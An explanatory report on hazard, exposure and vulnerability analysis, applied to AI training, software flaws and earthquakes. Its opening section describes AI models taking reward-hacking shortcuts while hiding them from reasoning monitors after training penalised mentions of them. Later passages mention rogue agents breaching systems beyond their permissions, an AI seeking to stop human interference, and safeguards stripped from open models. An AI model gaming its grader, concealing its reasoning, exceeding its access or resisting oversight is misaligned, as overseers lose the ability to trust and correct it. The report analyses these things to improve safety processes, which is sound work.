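In October 2026, Google provided an example from AI development. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that handles only the specific tests used to check a program. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble.

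The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

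Some rough arithmetic shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some batch of work at the start, and that the 26 per cent rise is a fair measure of their number:

| | Start of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have counted about a tenth fewer shortcuts, although the model was taking a quarter more. The number of hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled.

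Google did not present the incident as an STPA, and this reading is the author's own. The loss would be harm to people who rely on work that the model has not done properly. The hazard is that the model takes shortcuts that its reasoning does not reveal. In the control structure, developers set up an automatic grader, which controls the model through the scores it gives. Developers get feedback from the model's answers and its written reasoning.

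The control action is the penalty for shortcuts, and it can be unsafe in several ways:

| How the penalty could be unsafe | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| The grader does not apply it to a shortcut in the answer | Shortcuts pay |
| The grader applies it because the reasoning mentions a shortcut | Mentioning shortcuts is costly |
| The grader applies it only late in training | The habit forms first and may be harder to remove |
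| A faulty penalty continues until somebody notices | Hiding shortcuts becomes more common |

The second row describes Google's error, and the fourth shows why it matters how quickly someone catches it. In the loss scenario, the developers misunderstood their own training process. They did not intend the penalty to reach the reasoning, and they evidently lacked a check that would have stopped the run as soon as it did. In a worse scenario, a team would watch mentions of shortcuts fall week after week and conclude that the model was becoming more honest. An automatic test should therefore halt training if the grader's input contains reasoning, and someone should measure shortcuts in the finished answers without relying on the reasoning.

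An FMEA might have caught this. A careful team might have written a row for "grader receives text it should not have", but the effect column would have been harder to fill in correctly. The grader penalised shortcuts, the model responded to its score, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts, which looks like success. To see the danger, the team would have had to notice that the penalty and the monitoring used the same text.

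The danger was already known. OpenAI had reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and made it hide its intent. Google's safety report, in a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, also states that the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. In STPA's terms, Google had the right safety constraint but not enough control to enforce it in every run.

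Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed its Claude Mythos Preview model's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research blames the company's processes. That seems right, because one engineer's carelessness is a poor explanation for a mistake that two companies made and one of them repeated.

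The run Google measured was small and not part of any production model, so it could have harmed very few people. An STPA would list the same hazard for that run as for a model with a billion users.

### Studies of STPA on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues interviewed practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022, mostly for about an hour each. The interviews covered STPA as well as FMEA, and the researchers judged both methods useful but hard to adopt.

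That result is fairly encouraging, but the participants might be expected to be sympathetic, since they all already worked on social and ethical risks and the researchers recruited them through their own networks and through other participants. Only two were engineers and the rest were researchers, advisers and managers, so the study offers little evidence of how the people who write the code would take to drawing control diagrams. Rismani and colleagues also summarise a less encouraging earlier study, in which Martelaro and colleagues conducted eight interviews and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They cited weak incentives, the pace of development and a tendency to underestimate the work involved.

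Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried out both FMEA and STPA on a system that generates images from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed eight experts who had developed or evaluated such systems. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that block unwanted requests and images, and a filmmaker using the finished product to sketch scenes for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

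| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Hazards (STPA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 3 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 3 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 9 | 47 |

The equal totals for failure modes and unsafe control actions don't show that the methods are equally thorough, because the lists were not meant to be complete and their lengths depended on how much the analysts chose to examine. For the training data, they worked through four of the six control actions in their diagram, and for the filmmaker's FMEA, three of the seven steps in the creative process.

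Both methods identified a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages may also remove new English words. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the product may not recognise words used by artists from those groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements delivers them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter that checks finished images, so it can't use them to correct the model.

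FMEA missed the late requirements because the analysts had listed the steps for processing data, such as "filter for adult content", and sending an email on time was not one of them. They could have added it. STPA has an advantage here because analysts must include both teams when they draw the control structure and consider what passes between them.

The researchers acknowledge most of the comparison's weaknesses. They did the analyses themselves, using what artists and experts had told them, and none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. A fairer test would give the same product to separate teams, each using one method, and have outsiders judge the results. It would still be hard to know which predicted problems were real. The researchers checked theirs against the published literature,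 which can confirm known problems but not new ones.

They also suggested starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because it is often harder to change how a system's parts interact than to change one part. People who know a process well can do an FMEA of it, while STPA needs someone with an overview of the teams and models involved.

### Adapting the method to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used the sepsis system and two other cases to develop a version of STPA for AI, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). The second case was an insulin system under development in Canada, in which a reinforcement learning program would set doses for a person with diabetes without a human approving each one. The third was the use of image generators to plan videos. Across the three cases, the analysts identified 14 losses and drew nine control diagrams.

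The losses range well beyond injury. For insulin they include the patient's comfort and autonomy, and for image generation, creativity and diversity. This makes the analysis more relevant to products that are unlikely to kill anyone. It also makes the analysis more open to dispute, because people disagree about what counts as a loss of creativity in a way they don't about a plane crash, and a company's analysts may not be the best people to decide.

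PHASE also allows for an AI component to change roles, as the sepsis warning does when a hospital makes it compulsory. The insulin program is a controller from the start because it decides how much insulin the pump delivers, so the analysts could draw a clear boundary around its operation. Setting a boundary was harder for image generators because their developers could not see or control much of what the models had learned. "Use of the product" was too vague to determine which hazards could be controlled within it, so the analysts narrowed the boundary to the making and sharing of a single set of images for a video.

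This is a serious limitation for general-purpose AI. A chatbot's users may plan a wedding, write software for a power station or ask about drug doses, and each use would need its own diagram. STPA works best when someone can describe the system, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the systems it will be used in. Rismani and colleagues hope that the method will help with AI agents, which act with less supervision, because it shows where humans lack control, but none of their three cases involved an agent.

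The most useful addition is a new kind of loss scenario, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model can do before anyone has changed the safeguards. This can happen even if the diagram was correct when the analysts drew it. Engineers who use STPA on ordinary machinery seldom have to consider this, because a machine such as a pump does not suddenly gain new abilities. With AI, somebody has to repeat the analysis after each significant change, and the time that takes is one of the main obstacles to using the method.

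The analysts knew some systems much better than others. For insulin, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For sepsis, she relied mainly on a published paper after one preliminary meeting. The image case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. It has the same six losses as the earlier comparison, so it is probably better treated as a reworking of that material than as new evidence. The researchers also tested the guidelines with graduate students and then revised them.

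As in the text-to-image study, the people who proposed the method also carried it out. They had the results checked by experts and against the literature, and they recommend that several different analysts work on the same system and compare lists. Nobody in either study followed a product after release to see whether the analysis had reduced accidents. Rismani and colleagues say elsewhere that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. That is a reason to take safety engineering seriously, but the reduction came from a century of practices and regulations, and it is hard to know how much STPA in particular contributed.

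### Whether the hazards need probabilities

An STPA produces no likelihoods, and Leveson considers this a strength. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she criticised probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that lead to it. Software has no failure rate to use in such a calculation, because it does not wear out as a valve does. If its requirements are wrong, it will do the wrong thing every time the relevant conditions arise, as the Mars lander's software would have done on every landing with the same false signal.

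Her other main complaint is that analysts treat failures as independent when they may share a cause. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant had several safety devices, including a refrigeration unit, a scrubber and a flare to burn off escaping gas, and all of them were out of service or inadequate on the night of the leak. The same management had let all of them decline, so an analyst who multiplied their separate chances of failure would have wrongly calculated that such a night was extremely unlikely. An analyst can correct for a shared cause once someone has spotted it, as the hospital could with its scanner. But poor management is much harder to quantify, and analysts tend to leave out what they cannot quantify, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

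One objection to leaving out estimates of likelihood is that people have to decide what to fix first. The partial analysis of one image generator found 47 unsafe control actions, and a product team might have time to deal with ten before launch. Without estimates of likelihood, the team will still choose ten, probably by instinct or by picking the easiest. That choice still involves a judgement about likelihood, but colleagues can't challenge it because nobody has written it down.

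Ranking the items by the severity of the losses they lead to is less helpful under the worst-case assumption, because a team can't use severity to tell items apart if enough of them can end in a death. In the sepsis analysis, even a model that fell short of its performance requirements could, in an extreme case, contribute to a baby's death.

The reply is stronger when there are dozens of expensive fixes to choose from than when a fix is easy. An automatic check on what text reaches a grader might take an engineer a day or two to add, and a developer can decide to add the check without knowing whether the error will affect 1 per cent of training runs or 10 per cent. Leveson's approach also makes more sense early in a design, when designers can still remove a hazard altogether, than for an old plant with a fixed maintenance budget.

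Some systemic hazards can be counted. Anthropic's review found problems in more than 10 per cent of its environments, and the exposure of its model's reasoning affected about 8 per cent of episodes. A company could also look up how many of its last 50 safety requirements arrived late. These frequencies would be useful in planning the next round of training.

The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than one would expect from the argument. The loss scenarios from an STPA can go into the first column of Kaplan and Garrick's table. The analyst can then use records to fill in the likelihood where they exist, as they may for an insulin pump. For a model whose next update may give it abilities that nobody has tested, the analyst may have to enter "unknown". That is better than inventing a figure such as 1 in 100,000, as long as nobody later treats "unknown" as zero when adding up the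 column.

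## How exposure is measured and reduced

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes worst-case conditions around a hazard and does not estimate how many people it could reach. A council needs that estimate when choosing where to build a flood wall, as does a developer when deciding who may use a new AI model.

### Laying one map over another

Disaster scientists measure exposure with two maps. One shows how intense the hazard would be at each place, such as the depth of water in a flood. The other shows where people, buildings and roads are. They overlay the maps and count what falls within each band of intensity.

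The first map depends on how rare an event the analyst has in mind. Scientists often describe rarity by the return period, which PreventionWeb's *Hazard* explains as how often to expect an event of a given intensity. A 100-year flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any one year. For an invented town, the count of homes might look like this:

| Depth of water at the house | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 500-year flood |
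|---|---|---|---|
| Under half a metre | 80 | 600 | 900 |
| Half a metre to 1.5 metres | 10 | 250 | 700 |
| Over 1.5 metres | 0 | 50 | 400 |
| All homes reached | 90 | 900 | 2,000 |

The 500-year flood puts eight times as many homes under deep water, where people are most likely to drown, as the 100-year flood does. The bottom row alone doesn't show this, because its figure only slightly more than doubles. The table also doesn't predict damage, because a caravan and a brick house each count as one home.

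Analysts can measure how exposure has changed by estimating how many homes a past flood would reach today. If a flood in 1953 reached 300 homes and the same flood would reach 900 now, exposure has grown because the council let builders put 600 houses on the flood plain, even though the river is no more dangerous. The historical record is too short for rare events, so analysts use a computer to generate thousands of possible floods that are consistent with it. INFORM, an index of humanitarian risk, merges hazard and exposure into one dimension. This is convenient for ranking countries, but it would hide that the added risk came from the council's planning decisions.

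Measuring exposure also requires choosing what to count. A count of buildings gives a town's only hospital the same weight as any other building, and a map of where people sleep doesn't show the pupils who spend the day in a riverside school.

### Counting what an AI system can reach

Exposure to software depends much more on access than on distance. For an AI system, exposure covers the people who use the model, the systems an agent may act on, and the services that depend on the model. A developer can count users from its account records, and a company can look up the permissions it has given an agent. Dependent services are harder to count, because a hospital may buy scheduling software without knowing which model it uses. Where records are missing, researchers can ask experts to rate how exposed each sector is.

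Exposure to an AI agent's mistakes can be measured by level of permission, much as exposure to a flood is measured by depth of water. Suppose a company lets a coding agent read 400 code repositories, edit 60 of them, and deploy changes to five. Those five are the only ones where the agent's mistake could reach customers before a person has seen it. Cutting the five to two would remove most of the worst exposure, though the agent would still have access to all 400.

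However, an agent can also reach systems it has no permission to use. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems this year. Presumably the agents had permission to use few of those systems. A careful count of exposed systems would include any that an agent could get into if it ignored its instructions, starting with the other machines on its network.

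### An attack on a scheme that nobody used

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. In July 2026, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on it. The Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack with occasional guidance from one researcher. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

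The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing it.

The hazard was serious, but exposure was almost nil because HAWK was only a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, and nobody had deployed it. In a widely used scheme, this would have been an emergency. As it was, no software had to change, and no customer had to worry about forged signatures.

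NIST publishes proposals so that outsiders can attack them before anyone relies on them. An earlier candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The competition keeps exposure low during the years when researchers are most likely to find new flaws. If HAWK had won and been built into browsers and banking apps, the same 60 hours of work would have put users at risk, at least those with the smallest keys.

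### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages. It runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language outsiders can identify, according to *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* in The Indian Express. In October 2026, PHP's developers announced two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.

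One flaw occurs when a request runs out of memory, and PHP may then treat half-finished data as valid. In the other, information left over from one request can affect the next. Either could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in, and both had existed for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, writes that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI.

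PHP's developers planned to release the fix and the details of the flaws together, but some information got out early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives the timeline. The flaws' reference numbers began circulating on the afternoon of 20 October, and that evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. By then, people at more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after the flaws, some of them apparently to check their own defences.

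Until the patch arrived, most owners could do little except reduce their exposure. Cybersecurity agencies advised organisations that could not apply the fixes in time to consider taking their sites offline, which leaves a server's flaws in place but prevents attackers from sending it requests. Many did so. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* lists French prefectures, the Finnish government's public web services, Japan's tax agency, the Port of Rotterdam and the BBC among them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also took down some of its systems.

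Taking a system offline keeps out legitimate users as well as attackers. Australia's cybersecurity agency, for example, took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws, as ITPro reported in *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026).

The patches reduced vulnerability rather than exposure. A patched server is as easy to reach as before, but the attack no longer works on it. PHP's developers also suggested temporary settings for people who could not update at once, such as turning off upload progress tracking. They warned in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) that these settings blocked only some routes of attack and did not make a server safe.

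By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, but attackers had broken into decoy servers that researchers had made easy to breach, and the American cybersecurity agency had listed the flaws as being exploited. The first confirmed break-ins became public soon afterwards. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), a campaign that began on 23 October got into 25 servers through firewalls whose management pages should never have been reachable from the internet. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though more may come to light.

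The shutdowns and patches must have helped, especially as some of the most valuable targets were among the sites that went offline, but they were probably not the only protection. Nearly a week after the fix, 32.5 million PHP services still reported a vulnerable version, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). ITPro's experts point to the difficulty of the attack, which requires knowing how memory is laid out on the particular server. An outsider can't easily learn that without crashing the server, so most of the exposed servers were probably harder to break into than the headlines implied.

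The count of exposed servers was also very uncertain. Censys found 11.2 million services running a fixed version and over 60 million that did not reveal their version. The estimate of vulnerable services therefore ranged from 32.5 million, if all those with undisclosed versions were patched, to over 92 million, if none were. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some Linux suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number.

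A website can stay offline only briefly because people need to reach it, but some other equipment has no good reason to be online, and its owners can disconnect it permanently. In the same month, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) found that in about a month, the number of refrigeration control panels of one make reachable online in France fell from 1,324 to 131. Owners had mostly disconnected the panels rather than updating them.

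### Many users, one supplier

Millions of organisations were exposed at the same time because they had all built on the same software, PHP. This is correlated exposure, in which many users depend on one supplier and a single fault reaches all of them.

The average number of failures doesn't show how many will happen at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a records system that is down on 1 per cent of days. An average of ten hospitals a day will have no records, whether they use 1,000 separate systems or share one. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that 30 or more are down on the same day is less than one in a million. If the hospitals share one system, all 1,000 lose their records on 1 per cent of days, and none can send its patients to a neighbour with working records.

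The best-known example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security software company, sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers, and many could not restart until someone fixed them by hand. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

The exposure was greater than that percentage suggests, because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, and one crashed computer at a check-in desk can hold up hundreds of people. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Counting the services that could not run without these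 computers would have given a better warning than counting the computers themselves.

The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker and no mistake by anyone outside the company. An airline that had installed its security updates promptly was more exposed than one whose subscription had lapsed.

Shared suppliers can also fix many customers' systems quickly, as they did in the PHP case. IPinfo followed websites that did not yet show the fix on 22 October. On five networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96 per cent of these sites had a fixed version within two days of the release. On cloud servers that owners update themselves, 13 per cent did, rising to 23 per cent two weeks after the release. Some of the servers may have had fixes that IPinfo could not see, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

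The same update channel can deliver a repair or a fault to everyone within hours. After its outage, CrowdStrike said it would send such updates to a few machines first and widen the release only if those kept working. This limits exposure to a bad update but leaves the last customers to receive a fix unprotected for longer. A day's delay would do little harm with a routine update, but in the case of PHP2Shell, attackers were already scanning before the patch came out.

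A second supplier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weak point. A company that kept a spare website with another host would have gained nothing in October if both sites ran PHP. Likewise, a business that uses two AI products built on the same model gains no protection from a fault in that model.

### When everyone is exposed

Exposure might seem irrelevant in a global catastrophe, because if everyone is within reach of the hazard, exposure is the same for everyone. An analyst could then leave it out and concentrate on the hazard and on how vulnerable people are.

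A few hazards would expose everyone equally, such as a physics experiment that somehow destroyed the planet. But most catastrophes that people call global affect some places much more than others. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship from Auckland with sick passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. A nuclear war in the northern hemisphere would probably cool New Zealand less than Canada. The flood table's method still applies to these catastrophes, because everyone falls into some band but not everyone into the deepest one.

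Small differences in exposure matter most when the survival of the species is at stake. If a disease reached all but 0.01 per cent of humanity and killed everyone it reached, the death toll would be almost the same as if it had reached everybody. But about 800,000 people would still be alive, and humanity's survival would depend on whether they could rebuild.

Isolation has limits, because a remote island that escapes the disease may still depend on imported fuel and medicine, which exposes it to the collapse of its suppliers. Stockpiles reduce exposure to that collapse for as long as they last. They can also reduce exposure to the disease, because a household with a month's food does not have to go to the shops at the height of an epidemic.

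Distance is a much weaker defence against a hazard with intent. Unlike a virus, a hostile army might seek out a remote island, and so might an AI system that was trying to prevent people from interfering with it. An island with an internet connection is not isolated from such a system.

The claim also leaves out how exposure changes over time. A pandemic starts in one place before it spreads worldwide, and a new AI model has a handful of users before it has a billion. Exposure can be almost zero at the beginning, when it is also easiest to limit.

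### Release as a decision about exposure

When a developer decides who gets a model, it also decides how many people to expose to the model's mistakes and to harm its users might do to others. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few people first and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It released four versions of increasing size between February and November, and could have stopped after any of the first three.

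Staged release reduces exposure most when people with early access use the time to prepare. If security teams get a model that finds software flaws some months before everyone else, they can patch those flaws before the wider release. Unless they do so, the delay only postpones the exposure.

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can also restrict access after release by blocking users, filtering requests or withdrawing the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with suitable computers can then download them and run the model. Deleting the original file afterwards doesn't remove the copies other people have made.

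Safeguards trained into a model are included when its weights are shared, but users can remove them. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that removing them from an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most. People regularly download new models, train them to stop refusing harmful requests, and upload the modified versions for others. Casper said that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 such models.

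Most of the people who could be harmed have no say in these decisions and cannot reduce their exposure the way an operator can by taking a site offline. Someone who never uses AI is still exposed to a pathogen that a stranger made with its help. Once a model's weights are public, the remaining defences are mostly those that protect potential victims directly, such as patched software or better ventilation.

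Casper also estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If so, a developer that keeps its weights private only delays wide access to a dangerous ability, unless other developers keep theirs private too. Six months is probably too short to build a vaccine factory but may be enough to patch a lot of software, though the PHP figures are discouraging.

Open weights reduce one kind of exposure. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep working when a supplier goes bankrupt or sends out a bad update. But if thousands of organisations run copies of the same model, they also share its flaws, and each must install any fix itself. IPinfo's cloud servers suggest that this could be slow, even though their owners wanted the fix. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it would have good reason to keep the old version.

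## Why vulnerability makes equal hazards unequal in damage

Vulnerability, or how easily a hazard damages what it reaches, can vary so much that a weaker hazard kills far more people than a stronger one. The usual example is the earthquakes in Haiti and Chile in early 2010, although both the shaking and the buildings differed between the two countries.

### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti close to the capital, Port-au-Prince. On 27 February one of magnitude 8.8 struck off the coast of Chile. Energy rises by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, with each whole step in magnitude, so the gap of 1.8 gives:

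10^(1.5 × 1.8) = 10^2.7 ≈ 500

The Chilean earthquake therefore released about 500 times as much energy. Wald, Hayes and Marano reached about the same figure in their slides for the US Geological Survey (USGS), *The 02/27/2010 Mw8.8 Chile Earthquake Educational Slides*, by multiplying each fault's area by the distance it slipped.

Chile's death toll from the February 2010 earthquake is fairly well known. By May 2010 officials had confirmed 521 deaths, with 56 people missing, and attributed 124 of the casualties to the tsunami, according to NOAA's *February 2010 Maule, Chile Images*. Almost a year after the earthquake, the count was 523 dead and 24 missing, and 30 of the missing had been found alive, according to BusinessGhana's *Death toll of earthquake and tsunami raised to 523*.

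Haiti's toll is much less certain. The government's figure was 316,000. *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll* (Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel, 2013) puts it at about 137,000, with a range from 122,000 to 167,000, partly because the government's damage reports implied about 137,000 unsafe buildings, whereas engineers who inspected the area found about 80,000. *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010* (Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch, 2013) estimates, from a survey of 1,197 households, that between 49,000 and 87,000 people died. That may be too low, because researchers can't interview households in which everyone died. But even 49,000 is more than 90 times the Chilean toll.

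### How much the shaking explains

Magnitude measures the size of the whole earthquake, while intensity measures how hard the ground shakes at a particular place. According to USGS notes on the two earthquakes, Chile's fault was deeper beneath its cities than Haiti's was beneath Port-au-Prince, so people in Chile experienced weaker shaking on average. Lovett adds in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* that giant earthquakes release much of their extra energy as slow vibrations, which are less effective at knocking down walls.

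Wald and colleagues estimated how many people felt each intensity:

| Shaking intensity | Chile | Haiti |
|---|---|---|
| IX (violent) | 0 | 2,400,000 |
| VIII (severe) | 5,540,000 | 700,000 |
| VII (very strong) | 7,360,000 | 510,000 |

Chile had more than three times as many people in these bands, but everyone in the worst band was in Haiti. A rough calculation can separate this difference in exposure from the difference in vulnerability. If buildings were identical and the share of people killed rose tenfold with each step up the scale, one person at intensity IX would count as much as ten at VIII or a hundred at VII. Haiti would then have had the equivalent of about 2.5 million people at intensity IX, and Chile about 630,000.

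If the two countries had been equally vulnerable, Haiti would have lost about four times as many people as Chile. Chile lost about 400, not counting tsunami deaths, so Haiti would have lost about 1,600. It lost 137,000, almost 90 times as many. The factor is about 30 using the lowest survey estimate of Haiti's deaths and about 200 using the government's figure.

The result also depends on the shaking estimates. Three hours after the Chilean earthquake, USGS's *M 8.8, Offshore Maule, Chile* (2010) put only 3 million people at intensity VIII, which would cut the factor of 90 to about 50. But FIU's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* puts Port-au-Prince itself at VIII. If that is right, shaking explains less of the gap and vulnerability explains more. This is hard to settle because no known instrument recorded the ground motion near the Haitian fault. The assumed step matters most. If the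 share of people killed rose a hundredfold with each step, vulnerability would account for a factor of only about eight.

The time of day probably reduced casualties in Haiti. The earthquake there struck at 4:53 in the afternoon, when many people were outdoors, while Chile's struck at 3:34 in the morning.

### What buildings and institutions explain

Daniell and colleagues blame much of Haiti's toll on buildings not designed to withstand earthquakes and on weak enforcement of building codes. Luxury hotels and the United Nations headquarters collapsed, as did cheap cinder-block houses. An engineer Lovett interviewed said Chile had inspections and a building code comparable to California's.

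A building code needs enforcement, because each stage of construction hides the one before. Once the concrete has set, a buyer can't see whether the builder left out half the steel. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, calculated that 83 per cent of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in "anomalously corrupt" countries, those more corrupt than expected for their income.

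The correlation is striking, but a few disasters may account for much of it. Jaiswal, Wald and Hearne (2009), in *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach*, found that 25 earthquakes had caused about 80 per cent of all deaths from shaking since 1900. Comparing Haiti with Chile can't settle the question either, because the two countries differ in too many ways. Haiti ranked 168th on a world corruption index and Chile 25th, but 80 per cent of people in Haiti were also below the poverty line, compared with 18 per cent in Chile (University of Colorado Boulder, 2010).

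Chile also had more experience with earthquakes, which are frequent enough there to remind builders and officials of the risk regularly. Port-au-Prince had not had a major earthquake in living memory, so it had prepared mainly for hurricanes. A society is likely to be most vulnerable to catastrophes without precedent, because it has had no experience that would prompt it to prepare.

Some of the remaining gap also comes from rescue and medical care, which belong to coping capacity.

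### Damage curves

Engineers measure vulnerability with damage curves, which give the share of an asset's value lost at each intensity of a hazard. Here is an invented curve for a brick house in a flood:

| Depth of water indoors | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.5 metres | 12% |
| 1 metre | 20% |
| 2 metres | 40% |
| 3 metres | 50% |

An analyst estimates the loss at 1.5 metres by taking the midpoint between 20 and 40 per cent, which is 30 per cent. If the house is worth $200,000, the flood costs its owner $60,000. A caravan might lose 75 per cent of its value at the same depth, or $30,000 if it is worth $40,000. The caravan is much more vulnerable and its owner is more likely to end up homeless, but a council that ranked streets by dollars lost would protect the brick houses first.

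Similar curves can estimate deaths. Jaiswal and colleagues' curve gives the share of people killed at shaking intensity S:

share killed = Φ(ln(S/θ) / β)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is the intensity at which half the people would die, and β controls how gradually deaths rise with intensity. For an invented country with θ = 14, which is above the top of the real intensity scale, and β = 0.2, the curve gives about 0.3 deaths per 1,000 people at intensity VII, 2.6 at VIII and 14 at IX. In a city of 100,000 people, the expected toll at intensity VIII would be about 260 deaths. Stronger buildings would raise θ and so lower the death rate at every intensity.

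The USGS researchers could fit θ and β to past earthquakes only for the few dozen countries with at least four fatal earthquakes since 1973. For every other country, they had to use a curve from a group of countries they expected to be similarly susceptible. A curve fitted to past earthquakes also reflects everything else that affected past deaths, including rescue, and may be out of date for a city that has doubled in size since its last earthquake.

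### Social indicators

Damage curves for buildings leave out most of what makes one household suffer more than its neighbour. Researchers began to press this point in the 1970s and 1980s, when they objected to the idea that disasters were purely natural events and studied the social and political conditions that make people vulnerable (Hagenlocher, Thieken and colleagues, 2020, *Risk assessment*).

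Researchers usually measure vulnerability with an index of indicators such as income, age, health and housing. In 2003 the geographer Susan Cutter and colleagues published one for American counties that reduced 42 variables to 11 factors. These factors captured about three-quarters of the variation in the variables, so they summarise the data well, but that does not show that they predict who will suffer in a disaster.

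Poverty did not always predict deaths in Haiti's 2010 earthquake. An index based on poverty would have ranked Cité Soleil, the capital's biggest slum, among the most vulnerable areas. Buildings there suffered heavy damage, but Daniell and colleagues report fewer casualties because many homes had one storey and a sheet-metal roof. Doocy and colleagues found 33 deaths per 1,000 people in multi-storey homes and 19 in single-storey ones, so a family that had saved enough to add a concrete upper floor may have made its home more dangerous. Death rates did not differ reliably with a household's education.

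Poverty better predicted what happened afterwards. The people still living in camps a year later had been less likely to own their homes and more likely to live four or more to a room. An indicator therefore has to match the loss it is used to predict, since income may be a much better predictor of who can rebuild a home than of who dies when it collapses.

Hagenlocher and colleagues define vulnerability to include a lack of capacity to cope, as many social indices do. An analyst who then adds a separate score for coping capacity may count the same weakness twice.

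### Global catastrophes that start from a weakness

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical system it disrupts, how the harm spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it, whereas most research on global catastrophe begins with a list of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. In the paper's asteroid example, nobody has the technology to deflect the object, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply.

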